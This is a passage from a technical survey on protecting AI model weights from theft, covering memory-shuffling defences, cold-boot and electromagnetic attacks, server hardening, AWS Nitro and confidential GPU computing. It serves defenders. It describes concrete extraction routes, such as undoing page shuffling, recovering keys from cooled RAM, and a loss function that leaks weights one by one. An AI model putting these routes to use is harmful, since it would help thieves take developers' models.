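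CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver are secure, so it offers no protection against root, a malicious cloud administrator or code inside the serving process. This assumption also makes it unclear how an outsider would get the memory dump. Jain and colleagues attribute the method to earlier work they call TunnelS. They say it uses a modified NVIDIA driver to copy GPU memory over idle PCIe capacity from a host that isn't running the model. But the paper they cite is *TunneLs for Bootlegging: Fully Reverse-Engineering GPU TLBs for Challenging Isolation Guarantees of NVIDIA MIG* (2023). TLBs are small caches of recent address translations. Its title suggests that the paper is about leaks between users who share a GPU through MIG, which is a different attack from copying GPU memory over PCIe.

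The citation weakens the claim that someone outside the host can obtain a dump that way. An attacker who modifies the driver on the host has already broken the assumption that the host is secure. The result for rebuilding a model from a dump is unaffected because it rests on the researchers' own measurements.

### Could statistical matching undo the shuffling?

An attacker could compare the pages to work out which belong together, rather than try every order. In Llama 3.1 8B, most matrices have rows of 4,096 weights, so a 2 MB page holds 256 rows at two bytes per weight. For each page, the attacker could calculate the average magnitude of the weights in each of the 4,096 columns. Some columns tend to have larger weights than others throughout a matrix, so pages from the same matrix should have similar averages.

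Comparing every pair among 32 pages takes 496 comparisons. The whole model has about 7,700 pages and needs about 30 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer could probably finish in minutes. The attacker would then have to find the order within each matrix, but could work on one layer at a time. Jain and colleagues did not test an attack like this, so their result shows only that shuffling defeats brute force.

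Matching would be easiest if the stolen model were a public model with additional training. That training usually changes most weights only slightly, so each shuffled page should still resemble the corresponding part of the public version more than any other part. A company's secret model has no public version to compare with, although an older stolen checkpoint might serve the same purpose. Reshuffling would not help once the thief has a complete dump, because it moves the pages without changing their contents.

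An attacker may be able to undo the shuffling even more simply by reading the GPU's page tables, which list where each page belongs. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, so a complete dump probably includes them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read this mapping defeats CloakLM. The GPUBreach researchers have already worked out how NVIDIA arranges its page tables, so a skilled attacker could build on their work.

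Jain and colleagues intend CloakLM to make rebuilding a stolen model more expensive than training an equivalent one, not to guarantee secrecy. An eight-hour test of one method cannot show that CloakLM achieves this, especially for models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

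## Physical attacks on memory chips

Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, and cooling them can extend that time from seconds to minutes. Someone with physical access to a server may therefore be able to cut the power and still read the weights, or the key that decrypts them, without a login. Researchers call this a cold-boot attack.

### Why memory keeps data without power

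A server's RAM consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit in a cell as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the server has to refresh each cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells keep their data for much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Low temperatures slow the leakage. Without refreshing, each cell eventually settles at 0 or 1, depending on its wiring. About half the bits then match the original data by chance, so an error rate of 50 percent means that none of the data is left.

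*Lest We Remember* (2008), by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, was the first comprehensive study of the security risk from data that remains in memory after the power is cut. The researchers tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, the memory lost all its data within 2.5 to 35 seconds without power, and newer chips generally lost it faster. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an ordinary spray, about 99.9 percent of the bits were still correct after a minute without power. After they kept one module in liquid nitrogen for an hour, outside the computer, only 0.17 percent of the bits they checked had changed.

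These methods broke several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. In the simplest version, the attacker restarts the computer with a small program that copies the memory. Moving the cooled memory modules to another computer takes more work, but it prevents the original computer from clearing them when it starts.

### DDR4, DDR5 and memory scrambling

Later processors made the attack harder by scrambling the data, at first for electrical reasons. Regular patterns of bits can disturb the signals between processor and memory, so the processor combines the data with a scrambling key of pseudorandom bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, XORing the data 0110 with the key 1011 gives 1101, and XORing 1101 with the same key gives back 0110.

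Scrambling is weaker than encryption because an attacker can work out the keys from the memory itself. Scrambling 0000 with the key 1011 gives 1011, so every block of zeros reveals its key, and memory usually contains many such blocks. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues found in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017) that Intel processors released in 2015 used only 4,096 keys of 64 bytes for each DDR4 memory channel, so in an 8 GB channel each key is reused for about 33,000 blocks.

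The researchers could find all the keys in less than 16 MB of copied memory. They then moved a cooled module to another computer and recovered the key of an encrypted drive. The same method would unscramble any weights in that memory. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) had needed at most 50 bytes of known data to undo the simpler scrambling of DDR3.

At room temperature, an attacker usually has only a few seconds to recover data after memory loses power. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) reports tests of 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 °C. Most lost nearly all their data within about three seconds, but one 4 GB DDR4 module had only 5.8 percent of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and kept some data for up to two minutes. Three desktop DDR5 modules showed 50 percent errors immediately. A new scrambling key at restart would produce the same result, so a tester has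 to rule that out before concluding that the data has decayed.

The firmware company 3mdeb did not cool the modules, so its results do not show how long frozen DDR5 keeps data. Yitbarek and colleagues cooled five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules to about −25 °C, and these kept 90 to 99 percent of their data during a transfer that took about five seconds.

Servers have some extra protection because they use error-correcting memory. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) explains that the firmware overwrites all such memory at startup, since reading it uninitialized would cause errors. The attacker therefore has to move the modules to a machine that accepts them without overwriting their contents.

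### Recovering a key and recovering weights

A decryption key is useful only if every bit is correct, but an attacker can often repair a damaged one. AES software usually also keeps round keys in memory, which it calculates from the main key, expanding a 32-byte AES-256 key to 240 bytes. If some of these bits have changed, the attacker can search for the key that best fits the rest. Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when 10 percent of the bits had decayed.

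Weights have no such built-in check, but a model can tolerate some errors. The damage depends mainly on which bits change. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Changing one fraction bit of 0.5 gives at most 0.75, while changing its highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until the error rate reached about one in 100,000. A single error in an exponent bit sometimes reduced the model to guessing. The researchers also flipped bits in the model's intermediate results, which outnumbered the weights by about 156 to 1, so the weights alone can probably tolerate more errors than these figures suggest.

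Suppose a thief recovers the 16 GB of Llama-3-8B with 0.1 percent of the bits wrong, as in the 2008 tests on cooled chips. That is 128 million wrong bits. Nearly all the weights are between −2 and 2, where the highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 makes a weight extremely large, and this would happen to about 8 million weights. The model would not work in this state, but the thief could easily find these weights and set them to zero. The sign and fraction errors would remain, at 100 times the rate at which they began to matter in the RangeGuard test.

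Error-correcting memory could help the thief. DDR4 server modules typically store 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one wrong bit. If the thief can read the check bits too and the errors are spread randomly, correction would reduce the error rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.007 percent.

Many models use 8-bit integers instead, which have no exponent bits, but the evidence on how well these models tolerate wrong bits is mixed. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with OPT-125M, a small language model, in which 3 in 10,000 bits were wrong. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed badly in 26. In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected 8-bit language models failed at every error rate tested.

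*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used a cold-boot attack to steal model weights from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi ran image-recognition models with an Intel accelerator. Encrypting the model file did not prevent the theft, because Intel's OpenVINO software needs the decrypted model in the Pi's RAM. At −30 °C, the attack recovered 99.96 percent of the data, and the copied models lost at most 0.5 percent of their accuracy. Recovery fell to 99 percent at −20 °C and 62 percent at −10 °C.

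The researchers also tested error rates of up to 1 percent, at which the copies lost up to 70 percent of their accuracy. To repair the copies, they removed implausible weights and trained each copy to imitate the original model's answers. With 10,000 similar images, this reduced the accuracy loss to less than 10 percent. A thief could try the same repair on a damaged language model but would need access to the original's answers.

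For a large model, the key is usually a better target than the weights in memory. If the example server's operating system decrypts the weights, a thief who takes the drives and recovers the key from RAM gets an exact copy of the 671 GB model.

Taking the weights from the file cache would be much harder. The server's 2 TB of RAM might consist of 32 modules of 64 GB, and servers usually spread data across all their modules for speed. The thief would have to cool and move all 32 before too much of the data decayed. If the serving program decrypts the weights itself and then erases the decrypted copy from RAM, the thief has to attack GPU memory instead.

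### GPU memory

HBM is a type of DRAM, so it should also keep data briefly without power. But manufacturers stack the memory chips and mount them beside the GPU inside the same package, on a piece of silicon with thousands of fine connections, so a thief can take the whole GPU but cannot pull out the memory and plug it into another machine. HBM also runs hot, which makes the charge that stores the data leak faster.

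Researchers have found ways to read other memory chips that cannot be unplugged. The REcon conference abstract *Ice Ice Baby* describes a robot that extracts the contents of non-removable DDR chips in embedded devices and costs less than $1,000 to build. *Cryo-Mechanical Memory Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems* reports using this kind of method to recover encrypted firmware from a Siemens industrial controller. MITRE's *TID-109*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, rates reading RAM chips as a proof of concept.

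The method might also work on workstation GPUs, whose GDDR chips are separate parts soldered around the processor. With HBM, the thief would have to take the package apart before the data faded, without damaging the stacks.

An attacker might find it easier to leave the HBM in place, as Won and colleagues did with the Pi's memory. They cooled the memory and restarted the Pi from their own memory card, which worked because the Pi did not clear its RAM at startup. HBM on data-center GPUs uses error correction, so the GPU probably has to overwrite the HBM at startup, much as servers do with their RAM. Operators should confirm this with the manufacturer.

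None of these experiments used HBM, so the risk of a cold-boot attack on a data-center GPU is inferred from results on other kinds of DRAM. HBM's packaging makes such an attack much less practical than one on ordinary memory modules.

On-chip memory can leak too. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that exploits the separate power supplies of different parts of an embedded chip. The caches and registers on an H200, however, can hold only a tiny part of a large model.

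### Whole-memory encryption

Intel's Total Memory Encryption (TME) and AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME) can encrypt everything a server's main processor writes to RAM. The processor creates a new key each time it starts and keeps it on the chip. The encrypted form of each block depends on its address, so blocks of zeros look different at different addresses and do not reveal the key. A thief who removes the memory modules gets only ciphertext, and the processor loses the key when the power goes off.

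Yitbarek and colleagues concluded that strong memory encryption can effectively stop cold-boot attacks. They also calculated that the encryption need not slow the computer, because the processor can prepare to decrypt the data while waiting for it to arrive.

Memory encryption protects the memory chips but not the running system. The processor automatically decrypts a page when root or the hypervisor reads it, or when a network card with access to the page requests it through DMA. Core dumps and virtual machine snapshots therefore still contain plaintext. Some physical attacks also remain possible. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that a device inserted on the memory bus can expose encrypted data.

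TME and SME do not cover the GPU's own memory, which is much harder to encrypt because it is so fast. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and an H200 can read 300 billion of these from its memory per second. If one AES circuit handled 2 billion blocks per second, the GPU would need 150 such circuits to keep up.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a single AES circuit to do the work of several, with a little extra logic. In simulations, accelerators with the complete design ran 12.3 percent faster than with earlier protection methods. The accelerator still decrypts the weights as they enter the chip, and the design does not protect against attackers who measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

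### Electromagnetic measurements

A chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used these emissions to recover weights from two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which are meant for devices such as cameras and drones. The attacker needs physical access to the board, an identical board for preparation, and knowledge of the model's architecture and inputs.

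The attack works by guessing one weight at a time. Suppose the weight is 2 and the inputs are 4, 5 and 7. The products are 8, 10 and 14, which contain one, two and three 1s in binary, so the signal should rise steadily. If the weight were 3, the products would be 12, 15 and 21, which contain two, four and three 1s, so it should rise and then fall. The researchers compared the measured signal with predictions like these for every plausible weight and chose the best match. They could then calculate the running total up to that point and move on to the next weight.

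The signal was so noisy that some weights required up to 20 million measurements. Collecting and aligning the data took 11 to 12 days for the Jetson Nano and two days for the Orin Nano. After that, the calculation took six minutes per 16-bit weight and five minutes per 8-bit weight. The researchers report extracting 9,564 parameters on the Jetson Nano and 316 on the Orin Nano, from an image-recognition model with millions of parameters.

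At that rate, an attacker recovering weights one after another would need about 9,500 to 11,400 years for a billion weights, and 6.4 to 7.7 million years for the 671-billion-parameter model. The calculation is easy to divide among many computers, so a rich attacker could work much faster. But to recover the whole model in one year, the attacker would need 6.4 to 7.7 million computers as fast as the one the researchers used.

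Larger models also cause problems that more computers may not solve. In the deeper layers of an 8-bit model, the attacker has to guess four weights at once, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, unless suitable inputs make some of the products zero. Horvath and colleagues discuss data-center GPUs but did not test any. The two Jetson boards have one and eight streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA's term for a GPU's processing units), while an H200 has 132. An attacker would probably need several probes to separate the signals from the H200's multiprocessors.

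Memory encryption does not prevent this attack, because the GPU calculates with plaintext weights. Shielding, added noise or a random order of multiplications would make the measurements harder to use. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommends preventing physical access.

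## Restricting memory access on AI servers

Without buying special hardware, an operator can block many of the ways to read weights in memory. The kernel of an ordinary server can always read that memory, but the operator can limit who controls the kernel and which programs the server runs. These restrictions interfere little with a serving program, which does the same job every day, but researchers who train models need much of the access that the restrictions remove.

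### The main restrictions

| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactive login or permanent administrator rights | Staff, or thieves with their credentials, reading memory and files as root | Slower repairs, and more work to automate routine tasks | Flaws in server software, malicious updates |
| No debugging of other programs | One program reading another's RAM | Engineers can't look inside a program that has stopped responding | Reading the decrypted weight file, code inside the serving process |
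| Kernel lockdown and signed modules | Root loading a modified GPU driver or reading kernel memory | Every driver needs a signature, and some profilers stop working | Flaws in signed drivers |
| Only signed programs | An attacker's own tools and containers | Every change needs a new build and signature | Flaws in approved programs |
| Verified boot | A modified operating system after a restart | A signing mistake can stop servers from starting | Attacks after startup, old signed versions with known flaws |
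| Minimal hypervisor | The provider's administrators reading a virtual machine's memory | The provider can't debug problems on the server itself | Flaws in the hypervisor, root inside the virtual machine |
| One customer per server | Attacks by other customers, such as GPUBreach | Unused capacity | The operator's own staff and software |

When servers don't allow logins, staff administer them through a management service. It offers a fixed list of actions, such as restarting a server or installing an approved update, and none of them returns the contents of memory. An engineer who needs more access requests it for a particular task, and the access expires afterwards.

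Linux has a setting that blocks all debugging, even by root, until the next restart. With this setting alone, root could still load a module (an addition to the kernel, such as a driver) that reads a program's memory. Kernel lockdown prevents this. Its milder level stops root from changing the running kernel, for example by loading an unsigned module. Its stricter level also stops root from reading secrets in the kernel's memory, such as encryption keys. Neither level stops root from debugging an ordinary program, so operators need the debugging setting as well.

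Signature checks can miss malicious Python scripts, which matters on AI servers because much of their software is written in Python. If the kernel checks only the Python interpreter, an attacker can use it to run any script, so the operator has to check the scripts too.

In a verified boot, each piece of startup software checks the signature of the next piece before starting it. An attacker who controls the baseboard management controller (BMC) may be able to replace the firmware, so a component that nobody can alter must perform the first check. Guo and Tomlinson recommend such a component, called a hardware root of trust, and consider it effective against attacks on firmware.

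RAND requires dedicated machines at SL3. A machine that stores weights or their keys must not run less secure software or share its hardware with another organization. Dedicated machines can still put the next customer at risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that someone who rents a complete physical server may gain enough access to alter its startup firmware, so the provider has to check or reinstall the firmware between customers.

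### A stolen administrator credential

Attackers often get credentials by deceiving staff. RAND cites a 2022 attack on Uber in which the attacker targeted particular employees with messages and tricked their way past multifactor authentication.

Suppose a thief gets the credential of an engineer who has root on the example server. The server runs as a virtual machine in a public cloud, its operating system decrypts the weight file, and the same credential also gives access to the provider's management website. Before hardening, all eight paths in the table below are open. The operator then applies every restriction above and requires a second person to approve software updates and copies of the virtual machine.

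| Way to obtain the weights | After hardening, with only the credential | After hardening, with root gained through a flaw in an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Open the weight file, which the operating system decrypts | Closed, no login | Open |
| Read the serving program's RAM with a debugger | Closed, no login | Closed by the debugger setting |
| Load a modified GPU driver and dump GPU memory | Closed, no login | Closed by module signing |
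| Read the file encryption key in kernel memory | Closed, no login | Closed by lockdown |
| Create a memory dump or process checkpoint | Closed, no login | Closed if the operator has turned these features off |
| Restart with a modified operating system | Closed, no login | Closed by verified boot |
| Install a serving program that copies the weights | Needs a second person | Closed by signature checks |
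| Copy the virtual machine's memory through the provider | Needs a second person | Needs a second person |

Removing the login is the main protection against a stolen credential. The other restrictions matter if the attacker gets in another way, such as through a flaw in the log-collecting tool. Even with those restrictions in place, an attacker with root access can read the weight file. The operator can largely protect the file by having the serving program decrypt the weights itself, with a key that it erases after loading. None of the restrictions helps if the flaw is in the serving program.

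Requiring a second approver means a thief must deceive or compromise another employee. This works only if the approver can see exactly what will run, and it adds little protection if they approve an update after reading only its title.

Operators can also make a stolen credential harder to use. RAND's SL2 requires staff to confirm sensitive actions with a hardware security key, either every time or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. With a 60-second limit, a thief who has copied a password and a login token would have at most about a minute before needing the physical key.

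### How one kernel flaw undoes several restrictions

The kernel enforces the debugger setting, lockdown, module signatures and program signatures through checks in its code. The results often depend on values in the kernel's memory, such as whether lockdown is on or which account a program belongs to.

A flaw in the GPU driver could let an ordinary program write to kernel memory. An attacker could then change the program's account to root and switch off the checks one by one. It may be easier to leave the checks on and edit the page tables so that the program can read the weights directly, without using a debugger or loading a module. The driver's signature doesn't prevent this, because it shows only who released the driver, not whether the code has flaws.

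A flaw like this reopens every path in the last column of the table except restarting with a modified operating system and copying the virtual machine through the provider, which are controlled from outside the kernel. The hypervisor still separates this virtual machine from others on the server unless the attacker finds a second flaw. Verified boot restores a clean kernel at the next restart, but the attacker may have the weights by then.

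RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The four restrictions probably count as one layer rather than four, because the kernel enforces all of them. At SL4, RAND also wants hardware, rather than software, to enforce security guarantees at the most critical points.

Updates fix known kernel flaws, but usually only after a restart. RAND's SL2 standard allows up to 21 days to install security updates on production systems, so a server that restarts once a month could miss the deadline unless its operator can patch the running kernel. Even 21 days may be too long, since Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen sharply since 2018.

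Updates can't fix flaws that only attackers know about. RAND cites its own 2017 research, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering such a flaw and an outsider discovering it. The most capable states may know of dozens of these flaws at once. RAND warns that modest layered defenses that can work against an attacker who knows two such flaws can fail against one who knows 50.

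### Why training servers are harder to lock down

A serving program only has to accept text and return tokens, but training code changes constantly, and the people who write it need tools that the restrictions block. They use debuggers to find errors and profilers to find what slows a program down. They also write their own GPU kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) and sometimes need modified drivers or a custom operating system kernel. Researchers who study how a model works often read its weights directly. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software breaks its SL3 rules because it gives full access to the weights.

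Hardware failures also make access harder to restrict. According to Guo and Tomlinson, one failed server can set off a chain of failures that stops a weeks-long training run. With thousands of GPUs idle, managers have a strong incentive to give engineers whatever access they ask for.

RAND suggests letting trusted researchers fine-tune a model through two functions, neither of which returns the weights. The first runs the model on an input and returns the output of its final layer. The second takes the gradients for that output and works backwards to return the gradients for the input.

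A slightly more flexible interface can leak the whole model. Training software usually lets the researcher write the loss function, the formula that measures the model's error, and then returns the result. A researcher could write a formula whose result is the first weight, then one for the second, and so on until they have all of them. RAND warns about this and about any function that returns a single weight by its position.

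For work that needs more freedom, RAND suggests two alternatives. Researchers can run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave it, or they can work in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. The second option is more secure, but it is expensive and hard to provide for hundreds of people.

Operators can also keep most debugging away from valuable weights. Engineers can investigate speed problems and many crashes on a separate cluster that runs the same model architecture with random weights, which would be useless to a thief. Problems that depend on what the model has learned, such as unstable training, require trained weights, but those of a smaller or older model may be enough. Some faults appear only with the full model on thousands of GPUs, so engineers will still need some access to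 the main cluster.

When engineers still need access, the operator should make their rights expire after each session. A stolen credential with permanent rights works for about 730 hours a month. If the engineer needs only two one-hour sessions a month, expiring rights reduce that to two hours. A thief could still copy one GPU's weights to RAM in little more than a second during a session, so the operator should also record each session and reinstall the server from a signed image afterwards.

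RAND requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each request for a complete copy of the weights. The experts it consulted disagreed about how many employees should have any access to the weights. Some considered a model insecure unless the company drastically reduced that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

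### AWS Nitro

The Nitro System from Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the best-documented attempt to run a cloud without giving administrators access to customers' memory. AWS introduced Nitro in 2017 and now runs all its modern virtual machines on it.

Hypervisors typically depend on a general-purpose operating system to manage hardware and run administrative software, as AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains. An administrator who can log in to that system can often read the virtual machines' memory. AWS (2024) describes three components that replace this arrangement:

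- *Nitro Cards* are separate devices that control the server and handle its storage and network connections.
- The *Nitro Security Chip* supports verified boot and protects the firmware from unauthorized changes.
- The *Nitro Hypervisor* is a minimal program that separates the virtual machines from one another.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that the hypervisor has no command line or remote login. Staff can manage a server only by sending requests to a controller on one of the cards, and the controller checks and logs each request. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that the components never start outgoing connections during normal operation. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result.

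AWS acknowledges that this design prevents its staff from debugging some rare faults on the production server. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate hardware, much as an AI company would with a debug cluster.

AWS has also written the limits on staff access into its Service Terms, which Wilson describes as legally binding. A customer could take legal action if AWS broke these terms. However, the terms cannot prevent a theft, and a customer would have to discover one before taking action over it.

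For outside evidence, AWS hired the British security company NCC Group to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven claims:

1. AWS employees cannot log in to the host.
2. No administrative function can access customer content on the host.
3. Employees cannot access customer content on the server's own drives or on encrypted network drives.
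4. Employees cannot access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every administrative function requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs the use of these functions.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service.

The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They also found that operators could interact with hosts only through the administrative functions. Each operator receives a digital token that works only for particular resources and soon expires, and quotas limit how many servers one person can affect. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls. A malicious operator could still interrupt some servers, with an effect similar to a small hardware failure.

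The review relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on documents from AWS. Redford and Kuan did no practical tests and did not examine the code in depth. They excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and their software, and physical security. They could not confirm that AWS's information was accurate or that the real system matched the design. They also gave no assurance about later changes, including policy changes that someone might force on AWS.

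The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system without a way for its staff to read customers' memory. The reviewers did not look for mistakes in the hypervisor, however, so the review is weak evidence that no flaw accidentally allows such access.

AWS has since addressed part of this gap with the Nitro Isolation Engine, released in 2026, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that engineers have proved mathematically that its code keeps one virtual machine's private data from unauthorized readers. Unlike testing, which can check only some situations, a proof covers every situation within its assumptions. Wilson reports that the proof is 330,000 lines long and that a computer has checked it.

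The proof covers the functions that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. The engine is available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's main processor. Saidi's announcement does not mention GPU servers, so it is unclear whether the proof applies to the machines most likely to run a large model. AWS plans to let outside experts inspect the code and the proofs.

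Nitro keeps out AWS's staff, but it doesn't stop one of the most likely attackers, a thief with the credential of the AI company renting the server. The company has root inside its own virtual machine, and the credential gives the thief the same access. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS had a second goal for AI, to let customers load weights into hardware that their own users and software cannot read. Removing AWS's own access is not enough to meet that goal.

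### Published recommendations and evidence of use

RAND's requirements are the most specific, but they describe what companies should do rather than what they already do. They came from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Many of the experts believed that organizations already used many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. RAND reports this as a general impression, so it does not show that any particular company has restricted access to its servers.

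The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is newer and more general. Besides a hardware root of trust, it recommends:

- *zero trust*, which means checking every user, device and program continuously, even inside the company's own network
- confidential computing
- monitoring how users and programs access models
- human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service

The draft has no specific rules for debuggers or kernel lockdown, so two data centers could both follow it yet differ greatly in who can read the weights. It also leaves physical security, supply chains and staff vetting to separate work. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson state that AI data centers still lack established security standards.

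They warn that AI agents count as insiders because agents can act on their own. An agent that repairs servers should therefore have the same limits on administrator access as a human engineer, with expiring rights and a human approver for sensitive actions. Two-person approval loses much of its value if one agent can request access and another can approve it.

AI developers have published some relevant statements, such as the warnings from Cohere and from Anthropic and Pattern Labs about cloud providers' access. These warnings are not evidence of how the companies have set up their own servers.

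Tests on production servers would be more convincing. RAND's SL3 includes frequent comparisons with a reference configuration, and its SL4 includes automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. An operator could load dummy weights on a production server, give testers a real administrator credential and have them try each of the eight paths in the table. Outside testers could then publish which attempts failed without revealing configuration details.

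## Hardware that keeps memory unreadable to the host

Restrictions in the kernel fail when an attacker takes over the kernel. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead uses hardware to keep the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading a protected program's memory. The host can still start the program, stop it or cut off its network connection.

Serving a large model usually takes two TEEs, because the weights pass through the main processor's memory on their way to the GPU. One is a confidential virtual machine (VM), which the processor protects with a feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The other is the GPU, running in a mode that NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation.

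### Confidential inference step by step

Suppose the developer of the 671 GB model rents a server from a cloud provider it doesn't trust. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a sequence much like this one:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a VM image with the operating system, GPU driver and serving program.
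2. The provider starts a confidential VM from the image. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it loads.
3. The GPUs start in confidential mode. Each one accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and blocks the host from its protected memory.
4. The driver inside the VM agrees on a secret session key with each GPU.
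5. The processor and the GPUs produce signed attestation reports about their software and settings.
6. A key service checks the reports against the developer's policy and releases the key for the weights.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in its own memory.
8. The VM encrypts them again with the session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of RAM that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own memory.

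If the provider changes the serving program to copy the weights, the program's hash changes and the key service does not release the key. The provider's software also carries the messages between the VM and the key service, so the provider could try to intercept the key. To prevent this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic have the VM include a one-time public key in its attestation report. The service encrypts the weight key with that public key, so only the VM can decrypt it.

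Plaintext remains in several places:

| Place | Software inside the VM | Host and hypervisor | Someone probing the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VM's RAM, during loading | Can read the weights | Cannot read them | Sees ciphertext |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Holds the session key | See ciphertext | Sees ciphertext |
| GPU memory | Can read the weights through the driver | Cannot read them | Depends on the GPU |
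| NVLink between GPUs | Can send weights over it | Cannot read it | Sees plaintext on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell |
| GPU caches and registers | Can use the weights | Cannot read them | Would find plaintext inside the chip |

A provider that copies the VM's memory now gets only ciphertext. However, anyone with root inside the VM can still read the weights, so the image should not allow logins. The developer must also trust the makers of the processor and GPU, the software in the image, and whoever checks the reports and releases the key.

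Much of this system's design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied confidential mode on an H100 by intercepting communication between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. They note that an attacker who breaks into the VM effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, because the VM has full authority to configure the GPU. They also cite a dozen studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

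### Control of the decryption key

A TEE offers little protection if an attacker can get the weight key elsewhere. Cloud providers' key services are convenient because some already support attestation reports. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a thief with the developer's cloud administrator account could edit the key policy to grant themselves access, then decrypt the stored weights without attacking the TEE.

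The developer could run a key service on its own machine. It would then no longer depend on the cloud account, but it must protect the keys, secure the connection and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, although it is difficult on some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage of their own.

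The policy also needs maintenance. Suppose version 12 of the image has a flaw and the developer replaces it with version 13. If the service still accepts version 12, an attacker can start the old image, wait for it to receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

NVIDIA's developer mode poses a similar risk. In normal confidential mode, the driver blocks programs from running until someone sets a "ready" flag, which should happen only after attestation. In developer mode, the flag is already on, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The attestation report shows which mode is active, so the key service should check the report rather than rely on the flag.

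### Access control and encryption in GPU memory

Two papers from June 2026 disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts GPU memory. Jain and colleagues, who developed CloakLM, say it does not. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say it does, but they measured only speed and did not test any security property. The answer depends on the GPU:

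| GPU | Main memory in confidential mode | NVLink in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell B200 | Access-controlled, probably not encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Not used, since each VM gets one GPU |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, but NVIDIA does not specify encryption | Part of the protected area |

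NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory on Hopper GPUs unencrypted. The company considers this memory safe from common probing tools because it is inside the GPU's package. Hardware barriers stop the host and other devices from reading it.

The evidence on whether the B200 encrypts its HBM is indirect. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data it exchanges with its external memory chips, while the matching entry for the B200 mentions only encrypted transfers between the GPU and the VM. This difference makes physical sense, because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, where a probe could reach the connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this is weak evidence that the B200 encrypts its HBM, because the phrase appears in a passage about denial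 of service and could refer to data on its way to the GPU.

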